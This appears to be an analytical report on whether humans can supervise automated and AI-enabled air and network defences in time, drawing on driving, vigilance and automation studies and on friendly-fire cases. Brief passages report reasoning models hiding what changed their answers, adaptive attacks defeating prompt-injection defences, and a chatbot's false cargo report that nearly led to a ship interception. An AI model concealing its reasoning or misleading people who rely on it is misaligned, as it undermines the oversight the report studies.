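If an interceptor can't be recalled, the operator's deadline for overriding the system is the launch. An in-flight abort moves that deadline to shortly before impact. Suppose the interceptor in the example averages 1,000 m/s, launches when the missile is 9 km away, and takes one second to respond to an abort command. The interceptor and the fast missile close at 2,000 m/s and meet after 4.5 seconds, so the abort adds 3.5 seconds and gives the operator 8.5 seconds instead of 5. Against the slow missile, the abort adds about 6 seconds to the original 40.

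However, the extra seconds after launch are less useful than those before it. An operator who wrongly overrides the system before launch may still have time to reverse the decision. If the operator wrongly aborts at the last moment, the fast missile is 5.5 km away, well inside the 9 km limit, and there is no time for another launch. Being able to abort therefore makes it easier to save a friendly aircraft, but it also makes a mistake about a missile more dangerous.

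### How long people take

The largest body of timing evidence comes from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then signal the driver to take over. Researchers measure takeover time from this signal, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first intervention.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it probably reflects how long they chose to wait more than how long they needed.

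In experiments that compared a long time budget with a short one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had the long one. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. People use some of the extra time because they have it. The mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds therefore depends partly on how much time the experiments allowed, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates how fast drivers can take over from how fast they feel they have to.

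Other differences are easier to apply to defensive systems. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer to take over, and those taking over for the second time in an experiment were a second faster than the first time. In a handful of studies, an alert by sound or vibration saved about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual one. Each of these differences is a large share of a 5-second window.

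Some people also need much longer than the average. Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the group means, and that the analysis covered how long takeovers took, not how well drivers performed them. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took a mean of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If those times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for response times with a long right tail, about 29% of the drivers needed more than 5 seconds and 5% needed more than 7.8. A designer who allowed only the mean time would leave a large minority with too little.

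*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, discusses that experiment. It treats a takeover as having happened once the driver makes a first conscious input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees, because the time people take to get their hands back on the wheel hardly varies between situations. Takeovers take longer when people need more time to work out what to do. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Crowded airspace might slow an operator in the same way.

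The review also gives reason to doubt the simulators used in most of this work. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the figure from the experiments. But the manufacturers' drivers may have been watching the road more closely.

Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time budget suits everyone. Outcomes improve as the budget rises above the time a driver needs, but worsen if it becomes far too long, partly because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. The researchers propose setting the budget case by case, as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer, though they say the idea needs more testing. A car can request a takeover earlier or slow down, but a defender usually can't slow an attack. A defender could instead compare the predicted takeover time plus a buffer with the time available, to work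 out in advance which engagements leave a person enough time to supervise.

### Reacting is faster than understanding

A driver can brake within two or three seconds without knowing what is in the next lane. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how quickly drivers build up that knowledge. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a top-down map of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or moving at the same speed.

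Participants got the lanes right after about 3 seconds. Their count of the cars stopped improving significantly at 7 seconds, and their placement of them at around 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip. This order makes sense, because people have to find a car before they can watch it move. The slow judgement of speed is a problem for a supervisor, who needs to know how things are moving to project what will happen next.

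Participants who felt they had too little time did not do significantly worse than the others. If the same holds for defence crews, operators are poor judges of whether they have seen enough.

Experiments on hidden hazards, such as a pedestrian about to step out from behind a parked vehicle, give similar figures. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers in a simulator took back control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before such a hazard. Lu and colleagues report that these drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect it as accurately as people who had been driving all along. In SWOV's *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time*, a Dutch simulator study, 50 people played a tablet game while the car drove itself. Those with 4 seconds' notice looked at 29% of the hidden hazards, and those with 6 seconds looked at 47%.

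In the worked example, 5 seconds would usually be enough time to press a button, but probably not enough to find out whether pressing it is right.

### Why a driver is not a missile operator

Several differences suggest that defence crews would need longer than drivers. A car alerts its driver to take over, but an operator in veto mode may get no alert, because misclassifying a track does not trigger an alarm. The operator must also judge whether the system is wrong, while a driver can usually take over without judging how well the car was driving. The driver sees the road directly, but the operator may have only a screen showing data from the same sensors that led the system to its error.

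Other differences suggest that operators may need less time than drivers. A crew on alert is not distracted by a tablet game, as the drivers were. Operators also train for the task, and drivers took over faster with practice. A radar console shows speed and altitude as numbers, so an operator need not estimate them by eye as the participants of Lu and colleagues did. However, those participants were mostly young men at an engineering university who knew that a test would follow every clip, and Lu and colleagues think their results may underestimate the time that real drivers need.

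It's hard to say which set of differences is larger. The driving studies give a reasonable idea of the order of magnitude: a few seconds to react and roughly ten to understand a simple scene. But we can't tell from them whether a given crew needs 5 seconds or 9.

### The five-second proposal

In 2026 ARI proposed that the US Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Current Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets no minimum time. The proposal would make waiting for a person the default and require anyone who wanted a weapon to fire faster to justify it.

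ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* lists the weapons the rule would not cover. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles, are excluded. They destroy incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. Also excluded are counter-rocket, artillery and mortar systems, which intercept shells within seconds of detecting them, and "other inbound intercepts". The rule would mainly cover decisions to attack people or platforms, such as vehicles and ships, when time is not critical.

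ARI bases the number on driving studies and research on combat identification. It takes a lower limit of about 3 seconds from the driving studies, which found that people with less time cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about 7 seconds. It takes an upper limit from the combat research, in which delays of roughly 10 seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. ARI interprets that result as the harm done by waiting too long.

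This evidence supports setting some minimum time better than it supports setting it at five seconds. Lu and colleagues, whom ARI cites, tested clips of 3 and 7 seconds but no lengths in between. Participants' accuracy in counting cars levelled off at 7 seconds, but they needed up to 12 seconds to place the cars and 20 or more to judge their speeds. The upper limit has even weaker support, because working from a position that is ten seconds out of date is a different problem from spending ten seconds looking at a current one. ARI does call its five-second figure a conservative minimum and says it lies at the bottom of the range in which judgement is possible.

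A larger objection is that excluding incoming missiles, which leave the least time, would put many of the hardest cases outside the rule. ARI answers that physics sets the window in those cases, and it is right that a mandatory delay would be absurd for a weapon that has milliseconds to work. But an exclusion based on target type relies on identifying the target correctly. Patriot mislabelled the British Tornado as a missile in 2003, and under that exclusion the error would have removed the five seconds in which a person might have caught it. A statute could avoid this by excluding whole weapon systems instead of types of target, but a system such as Patriot engages both aircraft and missiles.

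Elapsed time also doesn't guarantee that the operator understands a track, because they may spend that time on another one. In the worked example, each of the eight slow missiles is on the screen for 40 seconds, so all eight launches would comply with the law if made at the end of that window, even though the operator has only 5 seconds for each missile. With 24 missiles, the operator would have under 2 seconds for each, and every launch would still comply. A rule based on how many seconds of attention the operator has available for each track would be stricter, but much harder to write and audit.

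Bode and Watts argue that automation has left air defence operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", and that speed is only one reason. A delay would give operators more time but would not make their roles less complex. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). ARI largely agrees. It calls time "necessary but insufficient" and says that operators also need training, displays that show the basis of a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. It also concedes that a delay could put US forces at a disadvantage against an opponent whose weapons have no such delay.

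The proposal seems useful as a rule about who has to justify what. It would rule out the clearest shams, in which a person approves an attack faster than anyone could read the screen, but it would do little for a missile defence crew.

### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just taken off from the city's main airport, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by US troops, and it expected retaliation. The operator of the unit's Tor-M1, a mobile short-range missile system, mistook the airliner for a cruise missile.

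Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reconstructs the sequence of events. Many of the times come from Iran's own investigation, and the Canadian team found nothing to contradict them.

| Tehran time | Event | Seconds since the misidentification |
|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator classifies the airliner as a threat | 0 |
| 06:14:19 | The operator reports it to a coordination centre, which does not receive the message | 23 |
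| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile | 43 |
| 06:14:56 | A detonation is heard on the cockpit recording | 60 |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile | 73 |

Three days later the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the operator had had "10 seconds to decide". According to the timeline, the operator had 43 seconds. Hajizadeh may have meant only the last part of the sequence, and he had an interest in making the choice look hopeless.

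Even 43 seconds would have helped the operator little if he had looked only at his own screen. The unit's direction indicator was probably off by 105 degrees, so an aircraft climbing away from the airport to the southeast seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. More time looking at the wrong direction would probably have made him more confident. The coordination centre had the information he needed. According to the defence publisher Janes, it had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier and might have recognised the alignment error if the message had arrived. The centre would have had 20 seconds before the launch. If the crew could have aborted the missile in flight, it would have had up to 17 more, minus the time needed to pass on the order.

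The operator had standing orders to hold fire unless the centre authorised him to engage. This was formally consent mode, so a broken radio link should have protected the airliner. But the launcher could evidently fire without the centre's consent, and the operator, who believed a cruise missile was coming, took the silence as permission to decide for himself.

Global Affairs Canada could not confirm that the operator ever tried to send the message, and it called Iran's explanation evasive. Canada was not neutral either, since 55 of the dead were its citizens. The case also did not involve a learned system, or even an automated decision to fire. A person misidentified the aircraft and launched the missile, and his superiors should have overridden him.

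The time before an engagement is valuable for learned defences too. Iran's report says that the unit moved at 04:54 and was misaligned afterwards. Four other airliners took off between then and Flight 752, and each would probably have appeared in the wrong place on the screen. The Canadian team thought it very likely that the unit's commanders missed numerous chances to notice. They had about 80 minutes to find the misalignment before the 43 seconds in which they could still have saved the aircraft. A comparable check for a learned defence would be to test whether it classifies known, harmless traffic correctly before anyone has to rely on its classifications.

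### Networks run on a different clock

An intruder's software can spread through a network in seconds, so a defence that waits for an analyst may lose more machines. Suppose an attacker takes over another computer every 20 seconds and an analyst needs two minutes to approve an isolation. The attacker takes over six more computers during the wait. If the defence instead isolates a healthy laptop without waiting for approval, and the analyst takes two minutes to release it, one employee loses two minutes of work.

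The harm of a wrong isolation builds up gradually, so there is no sharp deadline for overriding it, and the 8 or 12 seconds a person needs to understand a scene hardly matter. An analyst can take ten minutes to check independent logs, which no missile crew could do.

This holds only for actions that someone can undo. If a defence wipes a computer, the owner loses any data that was not backed up. If the software takes such an action at machine speed, the analyst may have less time to stop it than the operator facing the fast missile.

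## Noticing that the system is wrong

Unlike the drivers in the takeover experiments, a supervisor in veto mode usually gets no signal to act and has to notice one wrong decision in a long run of correct ones. The supervisor can't begin to understand the error, decide what to do or act until then, however much time is available.

Most research on how people notice automation errors comes from radar monitoring, cockpits and control rooms, where the automation followed written rules or an experimenter's script. The findings concern human limits more than any particular machine, so they probably also apply to people supervising learned systems. Learned systems add further difficulties, but most of the evidence on these comes from outside defence.

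### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols tended to miss echoes late in a watch. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, reproduced the problem with a clock whose pointer moved one step round a blank dial each second and occasionally jumped two. Observers watched it for two hours and pressed a key at each double jump. Each half-hour included 12 double jumps among about 1,800 movements. Mackworth reported in 1948 that observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that, so most of the decline came early in the watch.

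Such a decline could occur because the observer's sensitivity, d′, falls or because the observer raises the criterion after learning that signals are rare. The supervisor in the earlier example stops 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones. If d′ falls from 2.5 to 2.0 and the criterion stays the same, the supervisor stops 64% of wrong decisions and still 5% of correct ones. If d′ stays the same and the criterion rises by half a standard deviation, the supervisor again stops 64% of wrong decisions, but only 1.6% of correct ones. In 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, the higher criterion reduces false overrides from about 50 to 16. A test that counted only misses would show the same decline in both cases, although the supervisor with the higher criterion may be doing a better job than at the start of the watch.

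Raja Parasuraman showed in 1979 that sensitivity falls when events come quickly and observers must compare each one with a standard held in memory. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found a shift in criterion, a loss of sensitivity and more frequent lapses of attention. A missile operator who compares a stream of tracks with a remembered picture of a friendly jet works under conditions similar to those Parasuraman described.

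Combat crews have company, breaks and a strong reason to stay alert, so their vigilance may decline less than that of Mackworth's observers. But those observers got a signal every two or three minutes on average, whereas a good classifier might make only one serious error in months.

### Complacency

Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability justifies. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on it. Participants in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The routine sometimes missed a fault, which participants were then supposed to correct themselves.

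Participants caught about 33% of the routine's failures if its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% if they were in the group for whom it alternated between high and low. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures. Participants with several tasks seem to have moved their attention to wherever they thought it was needed, which is sensible but can leave a failure in the neglected task unnoticed.

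This result is awkward for designers, because the steady performance they aim for led people to stop checking closely. The constant group did so even though the routine corrected at most about 88% of faults, a poor record for a modern defence. A learned classifier that works well for months on familiar traffic would give its supervisor even less reason to check.

### Out of the loop

People also lose track of a situation when they only watch it. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris gave participants an expert system, a program that applies experts' rules, to help with navigation decisions. When it failed, those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had made their own decisions. They had perceived the basic facts (the first level of situation awareness) about as well as the others but understood them less well (the second level). A supervisor in that state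 can read out an aircraft's altitude correctly without questioning why the system has classified a climbing object as a missile.

Leaving the final action to a person may help them notice that the system is wrong. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared pilots who had no automation, partial automation or full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial than under full automation. The researchers recommend leaving weapon release to the pilot on performance grounds, apart from any moral argument. This favours consent mode over full automation, but it's less clear how veto mode would have compared.

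The evidence from driving is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when partial automation was on, but that the findings overall are mixed.

### The meta-analysis and its critics

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given stage of the work or also took over a later stage, such as choosing the action. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau ranges from +1, when more automation always went with a higher score, to −1, when it always went with a lower one.

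| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The results for situation awareness and workload were of borderline statistical significance. Tau measures only how consistently the results followed the degree of automation, so a value of −0.34 could reflect a second's delay or a crash.

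The trade-off was sharper in six experiments in which the more automated condition also chose or recommended the action, instead of only analysing information. In these experiments, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure seems to rest on only two of the six experiments, because most did not test a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people keep their understanding current by choosing actions themselves. If so, a crew that selects its own targets with the help of a learned classifier should cope better with a failure than one that only vetoes the machine's selections.

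This research provides less evidence about noticing than its frequent citation might suggest. When the system broke down completely, participants had to do the task by hand, so they knew from the interruption that something had gone wrong. But when a learned classifier mislabels a jet, it keeps running and the display still looks normal. Most participants were students, and the experiments predate the learned systems now in use.

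In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack model on professional operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer helped crews carry out test procedures at three degrees of automation, with a manual version for comparison. When a valve failed to close, the crews with more automation did no worse, and their measured situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so simple experiments cannot predict how people will perform in complex systems.

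Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the model in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection to the study was that the valve had failed while the computer assisting the crews kept working. The equivalent in missile defence would be testing whether Patriot helps a crew deal with a jammed launcher, when the question is whether the crew notices that Patriot is wrong. The study measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings mattered, not what the readings were. It may also have had too few crews to detect a difference, and the operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

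Given the objection about the valve, the experiment doesn't seem to refute the model, but evidence for the model is still missing. Wickens and colleagues concede that the original analysis included few studies of real operators in complex settings, and they say it is an open question whether it applies there. Designers can reasonably expect more automation to make failures harder to handle, but they shouldn't use the numbers in the table to predict how a trained air defence crew will perform.

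### Why learned errors are hard to see

A person who asks how sure a learned classifier is may get a misleading answer. Suppose a very simple model separates aircraft from missiles by speed alone. Training on jets flying at about 250 metres per second and missiles at about 700 has produced the formula

P(missile) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.02 × (v − 475)))

where v is the speed in metres per second. The model gives a jet at 250 m/s a 1% chance of being a missile, and an object at 700 m/s a 99% chance. Now an allied interceptor crosses the radar at 1,500 m/s. The model has never encountered one, yet it assigns a probability above 99.9999% that the object is a hostile missile. Its confidence measures distance from the dividing line at 475 m/s, and an object unlike anything in the training data can be a long way from that line.

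Real classifiers use many more inputs but still have this problem. In 2019 Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that, for a common type of neural network, confidence scores approach 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction. It is not clear that larger and newer models avoid this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions with no good answer, such as those based on a false premise, and found that extra training in reasoning made models on average 24% worse at declining to answer. Answering questions is very different from interpreting radar, but the practical point still applies. Unless engineers have added a separate alarm for unfamiliar inputs, a high confidence score gives a supervisor only weak evidence that the system is right.

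The supervisor also can't check a learned classification against a written rule. The system could generate an explanation instead, but Dykstra's warning about fluent explanations now has some experimental support. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. An operator reading such reasoning would usually have found a plausible account that left out what had changed the answer. Both models date from early 2025, and the experiment did not involve defensive systems.

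Errors in learned systems also tend to cluster. If a classifier mislabels one aircraft in a hundred and its errors are independent, the chance that it mislabels all eight aircraft in a formation is one in ten thousand trillion. If all eight carry the same unfamiliar equipment, the chance might be close to one in a hundred, because whatever causes one error also causes the others. After months without an error, the supervisor then faces eight at once and may have time to review only one. The errors are also harder to notice because the eight matching labels seem to confirm one another.

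A second model may catch fewer of the first model's errors than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Anyone who uses one learned classifier to check another in a defensive system should measure how often the two fail together before treating the second as independent.

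The errors discussed so far are accidents. An attacker searches for inputs that fool the system and can keep trying, so an error rate measured on ordinary traffic may be almost irrelevant. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences meant to protect language models from malicious instructions, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero. A supervisor who trusts a system because of its past record has a similar problem, since that record comes from attackers who had not yet adapted. An intruder may also want the defence to overreact. If the intruder can make a healthy server look compromised, the defence will do the damage by disconnecting it.

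The operator may see only the data that misled the model. Suppose half of a system's errors come from faulty data that also appear on the operator's screen. If the operator catches none of those errors and 80% of the others, they catch 40% overall, and more attention or time won't raise that figure much. To catch the errors caused by faulty data, the operator needs information from another source, or at least a warning that the data are bad.

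Outdated stored data can mislead both a system and the person reviewing its recommendations. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, a US strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, mostly children. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) attributes the strike to data in the Maven targeting system that was probably outdated, though Maven's exact role remains in dispute. Maven's developer, Palantir, has since changed the software to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. Maven is not a defensive system, but a reviewer who checked such a recommendation against the same old records would have found no discrepancy.

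### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It destroyed one jet and narrowly missed the other, but nobody died. Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier's strike group, which had bombed Houthi targets in Yemen earlier that day and was under attack from Houthi drones and cruise missiles.

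The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025 with heavy redactions, indicates that USS Gettysburg was poorly prepared to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning the raid. The planners also failed to send the air defence briefing to every unit involved.

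Two systems should have marked the jets as friendly. One was Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. It had performed badly for weeks, and Marine Corps Times reports that it went down completely for about three hours that evening and came back about two hours before the shooting. The other was the friend-or-foe system, which failed intermittently. Sometimes it showed old replies, and sometimes it failed to display one type of reply or to match replies with tracks from the ships' shared sensors.

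Other sources of information were also weaker than usual. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that the ship's helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning. Changing the watch is a good remedy for the decline that Mackworth measured, but the new operators did not know about the most important fault, which was in the friend-or-foe system. They also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the crew took the first for an anti-ship cruise missile.

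An aircraft's failure to reply is weak evidence of a threat if the equipment that listens for replies may be broken. Suppose that one in ten objects approaching the ship is a missile, that missiles never reply, and that a working system gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft. When an object does not reply, the chance that it is a missile rises from 10% to 69%. But if the system is down half the time, the chance rises to only about 17%. A sailor who doesn't know about the fault would still estimate 69%, which is about four times too high.

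The crew of the first jet watched the missile rise and assumed it was going after a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit. The second crew saw the explosion, then another missile coming at them. They turned on their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire on it.

The strike group's lawyer, who was not part of the cruiser's crew, noticed the error early. At 23:25 GMT, the lawyer saw friendly symbols where the display had shown a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ also reports that calls to cease fire were either not heard or ignored.

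It's not certain what difference those five minutes made. The cruiser fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26, so an order could have protected the second jet only if it had come within about a minute, and even an alert officer might not have given it in time. For the rest of the five minutes, though, the third jet and anything else in the air depended on the cruiser's crew discovering the mistake themselves.

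The captain, who has been the main target of criticism since, gave the order to fire based on a wrong picture of the situation. The case therefore shows a failure to detect an error, not a weapon firing on its own. The system involved, Aegis, is rule-based, so the case bears on learned systems only by analogy. The analogy is close where a learned classifier depends on friend-or-foe replies and shared tracks, because a fault in those inputs would mislead both the classifier and the people watching it.

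Investigators judged the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Nobody had told the sailors about the fault, so calling them complacent is slightly unfair, but the investigation refers to "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. It also found, according to Task & Purpose, that physical and psychological factors may have made it harder for the watch to understand what was happening. The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists the cruiser's lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", which means subordinates speaking up when they think the captain is wrong.

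The Navy investigated itself, blamed the captain most heavily, and withheld names and punishments. But the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted that he had failed to assess the total risk from the strike group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. The Navy later found the friend-or-foe software problem on other ships as well, and it has spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis deficiencies since the incident. Rule-based software can evidently produce clustered errors too when many ships run the same code, though engineers could correct this fault everywhere once they had found it.

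On Vincennes in 1988, the consoles showed the correct altitude, but the crew reported the wrong one. On Gettysburg, by contrast, the information on the screen was itself incomplete. Reading the label "unknown" more carefully would not have shown that the jets were friendly, but it might have led someone to ask why returning jets were not replying.

### The losses of 2026

Much less is known about two later incidents. In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) confirms that it was friendly fire but gives no cause. On 4 December, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected safely. US Central Command's preliminary explanation is "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over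 the Middle East* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has just adopted this phrase to replace "friendly fire", so it does not identify a cause. An official confirmed that US forces had fired on the jet, but Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether they had hit it. The investigation is still open, and neither incident is yet evidence for or against learned systems.

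### A false report from a chatbot

In September 2026 CNN reported a clearer case of an AI error reaching people who could stop it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The AI was a chatbot that an intelligence analyst had used. It was not a defensive system and did not choose or carry out any action.

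According to the passages of CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), the military was preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and called the operation off after finding that the analyst had produced the report with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

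Officials eventually found the error, but the analyst, who was closest to the chatbot's answer, had let it through, and so apparently had others who read the report as it circulated. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) says that the analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The newsletter article *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) adds that the analyst used AI again to put the conclusion into the standard format of an intelligence report. If so, the formatting would have removed signs that readers might have used to judge where the claim came from. This detail is uncertain because, according to Keating, CNN's report did not establish exactly how the analyst had used AI or how officials found the error.

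Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but nobody has explained what the analyst saw or checked. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a former Air Force intelligence officer, gave him a more modest explanation. Some intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, she said, but AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

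The officials who caught the error checked the evidence behind the report's conclusion, and they could do so because intercepting a ship takes time. A missile operator with five seconds could not have traced a label back to its source. The case also became public because someone caught the error in time, so we can't infer from it how often this kind of review succeeds.

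## Automation surprise and confusion about modes

A supervisor who has noticed something odd still has to work out what is happening. An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described such events in a 1997 handbook chapter, and Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, collected remarks from pilots who had experienced them. Most of the remarks amount to three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

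When deciding whether to override, the supervisor most needs to know why the system is acting as it is. If a part has broken, the supervisor should probably shut the system down. If the system is in the wrong mode, it's better to change the mode and keep the defence running. If the system has detected something the supervisor missed, the supervisor should leave it alone.

A system can surprise its operator while working exactly as designed, because surprise depends on what the operator expected. Woods and Sarter heard designers defend their automation after accidents by saying it had worked as designed. In a mode error, the operator does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another, like someone typing a password with caps lock on. This can happen even when the operator did not select the wrong mode, because some systems change modes by themselves in response to sensor readings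 or their own interpretation of an earlier command.

### Evidence from cockpits

Most research on automation surprise is about airliners, whose autopilots follow written rules. Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in 1989 and found that the automation still surprised about 55% of them after more than a year of flying the aircraft. That figure includes trivial surprises, and Woods and Sarter say most surprises do no serious harm.

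On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. French investigators could not prove what had happened, but they thought a mode error was the most likely explanation. In that account, the crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at about 150 knots is roughly 900 feet a minute, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute, nearly four times as fast. Airbus later changed the display so that the two settings looked less alike.

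At Nagoya in April 1994, an attempt to override an autopilot failed because of confusion about a mode. The first officer of an Airbus A300 accidentally triggered the go-around mode, in which the aircraft climbs away from the runway. With the autopilot engaged, he pushed the control column forward to continue the landing. Pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot in that mode, and the autopilot countered him by trimming the tail to raise the nose. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, and 264 people died.

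According to Woods and Sarter, automation is most likely to surprise operators when it acts without a new command, they don't fully understand it, and it gives little feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* names two main causes, poor understanding of the automation and poor information about its state, and argues that they need different remedies. The Strasbourg crew may have fully understood both modes. If so, a clearer display would have helped them more than further lessons on how the modes worked.

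Woods and Sarter found that pilots usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, not from its displays. A pilot might notice, for instance, that the aircraft has flown through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. Discovering the problem this way may leave too little time to recover. A missile crew is worse off, because the first unexpected behaviour may be a launch. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, also point out that awkward machines tend to need sorting out at the busiest moments.

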